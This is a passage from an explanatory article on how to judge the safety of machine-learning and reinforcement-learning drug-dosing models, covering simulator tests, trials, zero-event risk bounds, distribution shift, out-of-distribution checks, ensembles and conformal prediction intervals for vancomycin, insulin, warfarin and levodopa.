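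Policies learned from existing records are still rarely tested on patients. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of such policies, all published since 2016. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on past data, two used simulations, and three ran a trial in people.

### What simulated patients can test

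A simulator can compare different doses in the same patient, as in Namazi and Shakeri's tests. For type 1 diabetes, the usual choice is the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how food and insulin change blood glucose. Its 300 virtual patients differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how quickly their stomachs empty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts it in place of animal studies before human trials of closed-loop insulin systems.

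Frost and colleagues used it to examine the sorting of records into regular time blocks, which 43 of the 50 studies in their review had done. They began with real records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When staff raised the insulin rate in response to a high glucose reading, they typically did so within 14 minutes, so the reading and the response often fell into the same block.

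Suppose a nurse finds a high glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin rate at 10:24. With four-hour blocks, the recommended method pairs the new rate for 8:00 to 12:00 with the average glucose from 4:00 to 8:00, before the rise. The high reading then seems to come after the extra insulin, as if the insulin had caused it. This method reversed the order of cause and effect in more than 70% of such pairs. Averaging also hides dangerous values, for example by turning readings of 3 and 9 mmol/L in one block into a harmless 6.

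To see whether this matters for dosing, Frost and colleagues ran a trial with 30 virtual patients: 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. They used 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test. A separate program simulated a competent but imperfect clinician, changing the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. The team prepared the resulting records in four ways: with the original timing, as a separate decision every 10 minutes, in 2-hour blocks and in 4-hour blocks.

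They trained neural networks on each version with three algorithms, one that imitates past doses and two that learn from a reward. They ran the training 50 times for each combination and tested every resulting network on the 6 test patients, simulating 30 stays of up to 48 hours for each patient.

The networks trained with reward-based algorithms on the original timing did better than the simulated clinician. All the networks trained on 4-hour blocks did worse than the clinician and scored up to 60% lower than those trained on the original timing. Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect this when it used the same blocked records, and it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the networks achieved. A hospital that relied on this estimate could have started a human trial of a policy that was worse than current care.

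The size of the effect may differ in practice. Real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse, whereas the simulated decisions came at random times. The networks also received only glucose, the insulin rate, carbohydrates and the time of day. Still, the AI Clinician and many later sepsis studies used four-hour intervals. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times and using algorithms that account for the length of each interval.

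Simulation can also expose a system to emergencies that would be unethical to cause in people. But a simulator includes hazards such as blocked infusion tubes, infections or meals that someone forgot to record only if its makers add them. The six test patients in Frost's trial were new to the networks, but they were simulated with the same equations as the 18 training patients, so the test could not show how the networks would perform if those equations were wrong.

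Simulators built from hospital records need even more caution. In their reply to Jeter, Komorowski and colleagues reported that their sepsis model predicted 22.47% mortality in 2.5 million virtual patient courses treated according to the clinicians' policy, compared with 22.5% in reality. The close match shows that the model reproduces the average result of what doctors already do, but it gives little assurance about doses that doctors rarely choose, which are the ones a new policy would add.

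### Randomised trials

Random allocation removes the problem of unrecorded causes, because doctors' impressions no longer decide who gets which treatment. In the earlier example, a coin toss would put about 250 patients who looked well and 250 who looked ill into each group. About 100 of the 500 patients on the drug would die (20%), compared with about 125 of the 500 others (25%). The trial would show that the drug helps, even though nobody recorded how the patients looked.

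A trial needs more patients to detect a smaller benefit. If a dosing system reduced sepsis mortality from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 22% to 8%, as the AI Clinician's estimated values suggest, would take only about 100 patients in each group, provided that doctors followed the system's advice.

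Insulin is easier to study because glucose responds within hours and sensors measure it every few minutes. A trial with only a few people can therefore show whether a system controls average glucose about as well as the alternative. The 15-person trial of the neural-net artificial pancreas made this comparison between the network and the algorithm it copies. Nobody approved individual doses, so the result reflects the network's own dosing, though under close supervision.

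Severe harms are too rare for a trial of that size to detect reliably. Fifteen people used the network for 20 hours each, a total of 12.5 days. If it caused a seizure from low glucose once per user per year, which would be an alarming rate, the chance of one occurring during the trial would be only about 3%. The chance would have been about 11% in the pilot of the smaller AIDANET network, which also doses without approval and was used by six people for a week each. Neither study could provide much evidence about rare sensor faults or unusual illnesses either.

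When a person approves the doses, a trial measures the combined effect of the software and that person. ABC4D, for example, is an adaptive insulin calculator that does not use a neural network. In its randomised trial, users turned down about a fifth of the recommended doses, so the glucose results can't show what would have happened if users had accepted every dose.

Physicians confirmed the doses in the 16-patient trial of the reinforcement-learning insulin system. If a physician corrects a dangerous dose, the patient is protected, but the trial's outcomes don't include the harm that dose would have caused. Researchers should therefore report every rejected or altered dose, along with the software's original recommendation. Without that list, a good trial result for a supervised system is poor evidence that the same network can safely deliver insulin without supervision.

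## What a good record shows about the next patient

Suppose a hospital has used a dosing model for vancomycin in 3,000 patients, and none has been seriously harmed by a dose. This record is larger than most trials, and it is evidence that serious harm is rare on average. It is much weaker evidence that the model is safe for the example patient, because few of the 3,000 had falling kidney function like hers.

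### The rule of three

If every patient has the same risk p of harm, one patient escapes harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent patients all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the risk at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For a small risk, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

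p ≈ 3 ÷ n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. For 3,000 patients, the bound is 0.1%, or one in a thousand. The true risk may be far lower, but if it were higher than 0.1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 patients. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to 0.15%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed that their operations caused no deaths. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the risk of such an injury could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

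In small groups, the approximation is slightly too high. For 20 patients it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%. If only 20 of the hospital's 3,000 patients had rapidly falling kidney function, the record is compatible with harm to about one in seven patients like the constructed one. If the model's doses harmed one in ten such patients, there would still be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 were unharmed.

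A high bound shows only that there is little evidence about the risk, which may still be low. The rule is therefore a poor way to compare treatments, since a new model with 20 harmless uses isn't necessarily more dangerous than an old protocol with 3,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that the rule gives increasingly pessimistic results when people combine risks. For example, if none of five kinds of harm occurred in 3,000 patients, adding the five bounds gives 0.5%. But no patient suffered any of the five, so the bound on the risk of any of them occurring is still 0.1%.

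The rule also leaves out what people knew before they saw the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining that knowledge openly with the data, because deliberately cautious bounds can distort later decisions. Suppose pharmacists expect the model to harm about 1% of patients with failing kidneys, and give this opinion as much weight as results from 100 patients. A standard calculation puts their 95% upper bound at 3.0% before they see any patients and 2.5% after 20 are treated without harm. That is much lower than 14%, but nearly all the reassurance comes from the pharmacists' opinion. If they formed it by watching the model treat people with healthy kidneys, it may be wrong for the constructed patient.

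### How long a system must run without failure

For a device that runs continuously, such as an insulin pump, hours of use are more natural to count than patients. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a period without failure implies for software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier opinion about it. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of running for a further time t without failure is:

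t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. An observer who relied on testing alone would need to have seen a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to give such a system an even chance of running for another billion.

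In the 15-person trial of the neural-net artificial pancreas, people used the network for a total of 12.5 days without a serious adverse event. By this formula, that gives an even chance of another 12.5 days of use without such an event, a total that a thousand people wearing the device would reach in 18 minutes.

The engineers knew more than this calculation assumes, because of their earlier tests. Such knowledge can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence has to come from the knowledge itself. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting another million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began.

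Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time, because the common ones show up first. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time. Reaching an average of 289 took 22 times that much running time, and reaching 1,054 took about 70 times that much. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A dosing network could have similar faults that affect only very unusual combinations of age, illness and laboratory results.

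Most dosing models don't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk when it takes over a task at which people often fail. Most vancomycin doses in Singapore missed their target, and a few hundred patients would be enough to show whether a model does much better. A record of that size would reveal little about a fatal error that occurs once in 10,000 patients. Separate protection against such errors helps, like the dose limits around the network. British nuclear guidance at the time took this approach. Under it, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

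In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier message but said that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, but the main doubt is then whether the test set-up is right. The same doubt applies to a dosing model's record with simulated patients, however many there are.

### Choosing which patients to compare her with

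The constructed patient belongs to many groups, and each group gives a different bound. The numbers below are hypothetical, and none of the patients was harmed.

| Patients in the record | Number | 95% upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received vancomycin | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Those with rapidly falling kidney function | 20 | 14% |
| Those who also weighed 70–80 kg | 5 | 45% |
| Those who were also on a vasopressor | 1 | 95% |

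A narrower group of past patients resembles the next patient more closely but provides less evidence. Statistics alone can't settle which group to use, because no two patients are alike in every respect and someone has to decide which differences matter. Pharmacology gives good reasons to separate patients by kidney function, but much weaker ones to separate a 75 kg patient from an 85 kg one.

For a network, the comparison must also include whatever changes its recommendation. If it gives a strange dose whenever a laboratory value is missing, patients with complete records are the wrong comparison for a patient missing that value, even if their bodies are identical. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, or how similar the problems they solve are. A hospital can use software to look for patients unlike those the network learned from, but someone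 must still choose which differences count.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 harmless cases were 20 doses given to each of 150 patients. A person who tolerated the first ten doses will probably tolerate the next ten, so the 20 doses aren't separate tests. It is safer to count the 150 patients, which gives a bound of 2% per patient.

### When the hospital or its practice changes

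Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or practices in a model's training data and those where it is now used. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a regression model that warns of sepsis and doesn't recommend doses. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the patient with sepsis had the higher score 63% of the time, while guessing would have achieved 50%. Epic had reported 76 to 83%. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may account for part of the gap, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected far better warnings than the Michigan patients got.

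A dosing model can go wrong at a new site even if the patients are the same. For example, a heparin model that doses to reach the Boston clotting times would give too much heparin at a hospital using the lower Beijing range. Its excellent record in Boston would not prevent this, because the model would still be dosing to the Boston target.

Practice also changes within one hospital. Habli and colleagues note that doctors treating sepsis have moved from fluids towards vasopressors, and that new diseases and treatments change what counts as the best care. A vancomycin model's good record might come from years when few patients received other drugs that strain the kidneys. If the hospital then adopts such a drug as standard treatment, a vancomycin dose that used to be safe may become harmful. Zhao warns that developers can miss such changes when they divide records at random into training and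 test sets, because both sets then contain the same mixture of years and hospitals. Testing on later years or other hospitals is more demanding.

The model can cause a shift itself. Zhao distinguishes a prediction's accuracy in a new population from the performance of a policy, whose doses change the patients it will be applied to next. If a vancomycin policy gives lower doses than doctors used to, patients will have lower drug concentrations when the policy chooses their next dose. Its training data may include few such concentrations. The further a policy departs from past practice, the less its training records can show about the situations it creates.

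The track record also stops applying directly once the network is retrained, because the new version may correct a known error and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. The 3,000 harmless cases from the old version are still relevant if the developers can show that the two versions recommend nearly the same doses, but the hospital can't simply add the next 1,000 patients and claim a record of 4,000.

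### Harms that nobody noticed

The rule of three covers only recorded harms. Sepsis can damage the kidneys, as vancomycin can, so when a patient with sepsis develops kidney failure, staff may blame the infection rather than the drug. Too low a dose is even easier to overlook, because a death from an undertreated infection looks like a death from a severe one.

If staff recognise only a quarter of the harms a model causes, 3,000 patients without a recorded harm give an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of recognised harm and 0.4% on the rate of all harm. The hospital would need a separate investigation to learn what share staff recognise. For example, experts could review a random sample of cases without knowing how each dose was chosen, or compare the rate of kidney failure with the rate in similar patients treated without the model.

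Blood levels give more information than injuries do. Suppose the hospital measured blood levels in all 20 patients with falling kidney function and found 8 above the target range. This would reveal a serious dosing problem even though none of the 20 had a recorded injury. A count of zero is most reassuring when staff were checking for a problem common enough to appear in a group that size.

### Doses that clinicians corrected

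If doctors approved each dose before a nurse gave it, as in the insulin trial in which physicians confirmed the doses, the record reflects the combined performance of the model and the doctors. How much the doctors contributed may be unclear. Habli and colleagues point out that clinicians gain little from the system if they work out every dose themselves and provide little protection if they accept its advice blindly.

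Suppose doctors catch 95% of the model's harmful recommendations. A combined risk of 0.1% could then mean that the model makes harmful recommendations for 2% of patients, since one in twenty of these would get through (2% × 0.05 = 0.1%). If the doctors later became less attentive and caught only half, the risk would rise to 1%, ten times the bound the hospital had calculated, even though the model had not changed. Doctors could become less attentive because, after a long run of good results, they believe they no longer need to check.

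Leaving the corrected cases out of the analysis doesn't solve the problem. If doctors changed 150 of the 3,000 doses, the analysis would include only the 2,850 they had already judged acceptable. Reviewers could judge how many of the 150 original recommendations would have caused harm, but they would still disagree about some, because no patient received those doses.

Zhao describes the clinician and the model as a joint policy and recommends that evaluators record how the software presents its advice, how clinicians can override it and how long they take to respond. A change to any of these can alter the results. For example, if a hospital moves the approval button so that accepting a dose takes one click and changing it takes six, the results recorded before the move came from a different system.

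### Why it helps to know how a treatment works

No record contains a patient exactly like the next one, but doctors can often apply old results to new patients safely because they know something about how the treatment works. Russo and Williamson (2007) argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that causal claims in medicine draw on both statistical evidence that an outcome depends on a treatment and evidence of a physical mechanism linking the two. Illari (2011) objects in *Mechanistic evidence* that this thesis is ambiguous, and she accepts only weaker versions of it. A modest version is enough for the argument about dosing, namely that knowing a mechanism can help doctors apply a result from one group of patients to another.

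Suppose a trial tested vancomycin only in people with clearances between 4 and 8 litres an hour. A pharmacist can still work out a starting dose for someone with a clearance of 2.5, because exposure is the daily dose divided by clearance, and nothing suggests that this relation fails below 4. The pharmacist can also use the mechanism to decide which differences between patients to ignore. For example, a patient's job doesn't affect how the kidneys filter the drug, so the trial doesn't need to be repeated for each occupation.

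A network's good results at clearances from 4 to 8 don't carry over to 2.5 in the same way. The relation between clearance and exposure still holds in the patient's body, but nobody knows whether the network has learned it. The network may instead have learned that most patients of a certain age and weight do well on 1,500 mg. Either could explain a good record in people with healthy kidneys, but they imply very different doses for the constructed patient.

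A dosing network that handles the sickest patients well can still fail on someone less ill. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 10, because load is a known source of stress and the strain changes smoothly with it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning usually fails for software, which tends to break down on particular combinations of inputs rather than under increasing strain. Many networks do change their output smoothly as their inputs change, but the change can be steep or go in the wrong direction, as it did in the networks that predicted higher glucose after extra insulin.

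Beliefs about mechanisms can be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. A plausible mechanism is therefore a poor substitute for testing, and is most useful for judging how widely a tested result applies.

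### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London used the mastectomy example in 2019 to defend opaque models. He argued that medicine often relies on treatments that doctors can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although why it works is still uncertain. He thinks careful testing is a better guide than explanation when the causes aren't fully known. If a hospital rejects an accurate model in favour of a simpler but less accurate one, patients' health may suffer.

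London also pointed out that doctors' judgment is opaque. A doctor who treats a patient unlike anyone in the trials weighs age, other illnesses and other factors, often without being able to say how, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. This is his strongest argument against demanding more of a network than of a person. A hospital choosing between the model and its doctors should compare their results, and it shouldn't ignore a trial in which the model's patients did better just because the model's doses come without an explanation.

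The comparison with lithium is less convincing for dosing models. A lithium tablet contains the same substance for every patient, so a trial tests what the next patient will swallow. Patients respond differently to it, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it and can measure its level in the blood. With a dosing model, the treatment varies with the patient's data, and a trial tests the doses that the model recommended for the participants. The next patient may have a combination of data that the model has never been given, and may receive a dose that it has never recommended.

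The trial is still good evidence about the average result of using the model in people like its participants. If the hospital knew only that the next patient could have been in the trial, that average would be the right guide. But her doctors also know that her kidney function is falling and that very few participants were like her, so they have a specific reason to ask whether the average applies to her.

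London's own conditions largely answer this objection. He would restrict a model to tasks for which researchers have tested it, look for the circumstances in which it fails, compare it with standard care in trials and keep checking it after launch. He also warned against using a predictive association to choose a treatment without testing whether the treatment works. His example was a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct under standard practice, in which such patients usually went straight to intensive care, but giving them less care because of it would have put them in danger. Since a dosing model always chooses a treatment, London's standard requires evidence of how its doses affect patients.

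How much an unexplained model needs beyond such testing also depends on who acts on its doses. Blackman reviews the arguments for and against requiring explanations and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. That distinction makes practical sense for vancomycin, because a pharmacist can recalculate the exposure before anyone gives the dose. A closed-loop system lacks that check unless its designers build it in.

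## Recognising a patient the model has not learned from

Before applying a model's track record to a new patient, a hospital has to check whether that patient resembles the people in the record. Overall accuracy doesn't help with this. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* points out that it gives no information about confidence in an individual prediction. The hospital can instead compare the patient's data with the training data, compare the doses that several networks recommend, or calculate a range around the prediction.

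### Checking one record

The quickest check is whether the developers intended the model for this kind of patient. A vancomycin model for adults on general wards shouldn't be used to dose a newborn or someone on dialysis, and software can enforce most such exclusions before the network runs. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023) mark the points in a safety case for an insulin controller where developers must decide whether a claim covers one patient or a population. The distinction matters because people differ in how strongly they respond to insulin.

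Next, the software compares each input with its range in the training data. The minimum and maximum are a weak test because a single record can stretch them. If one training patient weighed 210 kg, a patient of 190 kg would pass, even if the network had learned almost nothing about patients near that weight. A range that covers the middle 99% of training patients is safer. The recommended dose needs the same check. *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* (2026), which describes networks that predict drug exposure, advises keeping recommended doses within the range covered by the training data.

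Ordinary values can also form an unusual combination. Many patients are 88 years old, and many have a creatinine clearance of 110 mL a minute, but few have both. Such a patient may be frail and have little muscle. Because muscle produces creatinine, their creatinine level can be low, and their calculated clearance therefore high, even if their kidneys work poorly. A network that learned about this clearance mostly from younger patients could recommend far too much vancomycin.

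Finally, someone has to consider facts that the model never receives. In sepsis, these include the unrecorded fluid that patients lose through their skin and breath. Suppose two patients have each received 3 litres of fluid over two days and passed 1 litre of urine, so both records show a gain of 2 litres. One has also lost 1 litre through skin and breath, so the real gain is 1 litre. The other has a high fever and has lost 2 litres that way, so she has gained nothing. A model that receives only the recorded balance will recommend the same amount of fluid for both.

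No statistical method can tell these patients apart if their records are identical, but a nurse who notices soaked sheets and a dry mouth can. Developers can make this check easier by listing the model's inputs next to each recommendation, so that staff can consider what else they know about the patient.

### Distance from the training data

Software can look for unusual combinations by measuring how far a record is from the average training record. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for inputs that usually rise and fall together. For two inputs it is:

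distance² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are how many standard deviations the patient's values are above or below the average, and r is the correlation between the inputs. Suppose the correlation between age and creatinine clearance is −0.8. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above the average age and 1.5 below the average clearance fits the pattern, and the squared distance is 2.5. For a patient who is 1.5 above average on both, the squared distance is 22.5. If the data followed a bell-shaped distribution, only about 1 patient in 77,000 would be at least that far from the average, although neither value is unusual on its own.

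This measure can miss a dangerous difference in a single input. Suppose a network has 40 uncorrelated inputs, and a patient's creatinine is 2 standard deviations above average while her other 39 values are average. Her distance is 2, whereas a typical training patient's is about √40 = 6.3, because small differences add up over 40 inputs. The patient with failing kidneys would therefore seem closer to average than most training patients. She would also pass the 99% range check.

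Kushner and colleagues mention another boundary, the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training record. It can enclose large gaps in the data. A 10-year-old weighing 32 kg is halfway between a newborn of 3 kg and a 20-year-old of 61 kg, so a convex hull check on age and weight would accept the child even if the training data contained only newborns and adults, including those two.

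A patient can also resemble the patients in the training data in every relevant way and still get a harmful dose. If doctors gave similar patients too much vancomycin, a network that copies those doses will recommend too much for her as well.

### Disagreement among several networks

Developers can train an ensemble, which is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights or different samples of the records. The networks tend to recommend similar doses for patients who resemble many in the records, but their doses depend more on the random differences between them when there are few similar patients to learn from. If five networks recommend between 1,450 and 1,550 mg for most patients but between 700 and 2,200 mg for the next one, a pharmacist should review the case.

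Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis*, write that models are combined so that if one makes an error, the others can correct it. This works only if the models make different errors. Sirman and colleagues' vancomycin network does not receive kidney function, so a hundred networks with the same inputs could all recommend 1,500 mg for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Using different designs doesn't guarantee different errors. The GRU and the LSTM in *PMB-NN* both predicted higher glucose after extra insulin in most cases.

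The predictions of some kinds of model also tend to agree for patients unlike any the models learned from. *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (2025) reports that the five patients with the widest neural-network intervals all had extreme values, two for glucose and three for white blood cells. The paper warns that random forests, which average many decision trees, may give intervals that are too narrow in such cases. A decision tree sorts values into bands. If the top band for glucose starts at 300 mg/dL in every tree, each tree gives the same prediction for a reading of 900 as for a reading of 300, so the predictions vary no more between trees at 900 than at 300.

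Training ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which it runs repeatedly with different units switched off at random to measure how much the results vary. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) compares this method with a network trained to output its own uncertainty. Whenever the two methods caught the same share of low-glucose cases, a larger share of the second method's alarms were correct. Its predictions were still noticeably less reliable for one patient than for another.

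### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into an interval, using the model's errors on patients outside its training data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version.

Suppose a network predicts vancomycin clearance, and the hospital has set aside 19 patients whose true clearance it knows from blood levels. The sizes of the network's errors, in litres an hour and in ascending order, are:

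0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 2.8

For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the error at position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, which is 1.5. (If the position isn't a whole number, the hospital rounds it up.) When the network predicts a clearance of 6 litres an hour for a new patient, the interval is 6 ± 1.5, or 4.5 to 7.5 litres an hour.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, her error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places it is no larger than the cut-off, so the chance that the interval contains her true clearance is 18 ÷ 20 = 90%. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so the method is useful for a model that nobody can interpret. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* calls the assumption that patients come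 from the same population critical, and distribution shift can break it.

The interval in this example is too wide to determine the dose. At 3,000 mg a day, the patient's exposure could be anywhere from 3,000 ÷ 7.5 = 400 to 3,000 ÷ 4.5 = 667 mg·h/L, and the target range ends at 600. Changing the dose doesn't solve the problem, because she would need at least 3,000 mg a day if her clearance were 7.5 but no more than 2,700 if it were 4.5.

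The top of the target range is 1.5 times the bottom, so a single dose can suit every clearance in the interval only if the highest clearance is at most 1.5 times the lowest. For a predicted clearance of 6 litres an hour, the cut-off would have to be 1.2 or less.

### What 90% coverage means for one patient

The guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 50 of a hospital's next 1,000 patients have rapidly falling kidney function, and the intervals contain the true clearance for 25 of them (50%) and for 874 of the other 950 (92%). The intervals would be right for 899 of the 1,000 patients, or about 90%, as promised, but an interval for the constructed patient would have only a 50% chance of being right. Barber and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as they were right for enough older patients to keep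 the average at 95%.

Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual. When inputs such as age and weight can take any value, almost no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that people with exactly her values respond quite differently from people with similar ones. Barber and colleagues explain that a method that guaranteed coverage in every such case would have to produce intervals of infinite average width for almost every patient. Assuming that similar patients respond similarly makes the problem easier, but a hospital would have to justify that assumption.

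Guaranteeing coverage for every sizeable group also usually requires very wide intervals. To guarantee 90% coverage in any group that makes up at least 5% of patients, a hospital could use 99.5% intervals for everyone. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it (0.5% ÷ 5%). Barber and colleagues prove that no method can give the same guarantee with substantially narrower intervals.

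A hospital can instead choose a few groups in advance and calculate a separate cut-off for each. *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level* describes a network calibrated separately for each pathogen and antibiotic, although it predicts resistance rather than a dose. For a 90% interval, each group needs at least nine held-out patients. With eight, the cut-off would be the ninth-smallest error, which does not exist, so the interval becomes infinite. Even with 20 patients whose kidney function is falling, the cut-off is their second-largest error, so one or two unusual people can change it considerably.

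### Intervals for medication in Parkinson's disease

Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs*, used conformal prediction on the records of 631 hospital patients in Florida. They predicted the percentage change in levodopa equivalent daily dose, which puts different Parkinson's drugs on a common scale. Their models used decision trees, but conformal prediction works the same way with a neural network.

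About 75% of patients stayed on the same dose between visits. One model therefore estimated which patients would need a change, and a second predicted the size of the change for patients above a chosen cut-off. Everyone else got a prediction of no change. The team aimed for 80% coverage.

| Forecast | Cut-off for predicting a change | Average interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | ±13.1% | 79.5% |
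| 6 months | 0.95 | ±3.75% | 87.3% |
| 1 year | 0.95 | ±4.1% | 80.0% |
| 2 years | 0.90 | ±9.6% | 90.4% |
| 4 years | 0.85 | ±34.25% | 100% |

For someone taking 600 mg a day, ±3.75% is about 23 mg either way, less than a quarter of a 100 mg levodopa tablet. This interval is narrow enough to choose a dose, but it applies only with the strictest cut-off. Without a cut-off, it widens to about 79 mg either way. The four-year interval is about 206 mg either way, and Diaz-Rincon and colleagues concede that it offers little practical guidance. They also capped the most extreme changes in the data, so the intervals may be too narrow for patients who need an unusually large adjustment.

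In *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), the same team made the intervals wider for patients whose need for a change was less certain. The table compares these adaptive intervals with fixed ones, again with a target of 80%.

| Uncertainty about the need for a change | Fixed interval | Coverage | Adaptive interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | ±5.7% | 81.1% | ±3.5% | 69.7% |
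| Middle third | ±5.7% | 86.5% | ±5.0% | 82.0% |
| Highest third | ±5.7% | 85.4% | ±14.6% | 91.7% |
| All patients | ±5.7% | 84.0% | ±7.4% | 80.1% |

The adaptive method met its target overall, but in the group with the narrowest intervals it missed about 30% of the recorded changes instead of the intended 20%. A clinician would probably trust these intervals most. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues accept the lower coverage to get more precise intervals. Their main test also included only patients whose dose changed, and a hospital can't know in advance which patients those will be.

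A network's intervals can be much less reliable if they have not been separately checked against held-out errors. In *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, 95% intervals for drug exposure at a different dose contained the true value for only 46% of patients with one network and 32% with another. The paper warns against treating these intervals as measures of uncertainty without recalibration.

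### The doctor's dose and the patient's response

The Parkinson's intervals describe uncertainty about the dose that clinicians would have given. A narrow interval means the model can predict the prescription, but that prescription may be wrong. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues cite research that found medication errors in more than 70% of hospital admissions for Parkinson's disease. Similarly, a model could predict the Singapore doctors' vancomycin doses to within 50 mg, although about two thirds of those doses missed their target.

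A clinician choosing a dose needs to know how the patient will respond to it. *Compartment-driven Gaussian processes for uncertainty quantification of pharmacokinetic exposures* (2026) calculates 95% intervals for warfarin exposure in 32 adults after a single dose. The middle estimates ranged from 483 to 961 mg·h/L, although the doses already allowed for body weight. Each interval was based on 6 to 17 blood measurements taken after the dose, so the results are more relevant to people who have started treatment than to a new patient. The intervals also cover only exposure, and two people with the same exposure can differ in how much their clotting slows.

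The review *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* describes a neural network that uses four days of warfarin doses and clotting results to predict the clotting result on day five. It also produces a table for each patient showing the expected result at different doses. On data from another hospital, it was accurate in 84.0% of cases, compared with 81.9% for medical experts. If each row also had a reliable interval, a clinician could look for a dose whose whole interval falls within the target range.

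Those intervals would be harder to calculate than the one for clearance. Doctors gave 10 mg of warfarin to patients they thought needed it, so the model's errors for those patients may not apply to a patient who would usually get 3 mg. *Conformal Prediction for Dose-Response Models with Continuous Treatments* (2024) adapts the method to this problem by giving some past patients more weight than others. These weights can correct only for recorded differences between patients.

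*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* distinguishes two causes of a wide interval, a lack of evidence and conflicting evidence. More records would help if the network had few similar patients to learn from, but another measurement may help more if it had many who responded differently. Zhang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Is It Worth Collecting Additional Covariates?*, propose judging a costly test by how much it narrows the interval, both on average and for particular kinds of patient. Genetic testing before warfarin treatment is one of their examples. For the constructed patient, the obvious test is a vancomycin level.

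### When the model should decline

Abstention means the software recommends no dose and passes the case to a person or a standard protocol. The Anemia Control Model already does this when a record contains a wrong unit. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues plan to add abstention for very uncertain cases.

For vancomycin, the model could abstain whenever no dose would keep the patient's whole exposure interval within the target range. But if most clearance intervals are as wide as 4.5 to 7.5 litres an hour, it would abstain for most patients. Whether that is sensible depends on how well those patients would do without its recommendation.

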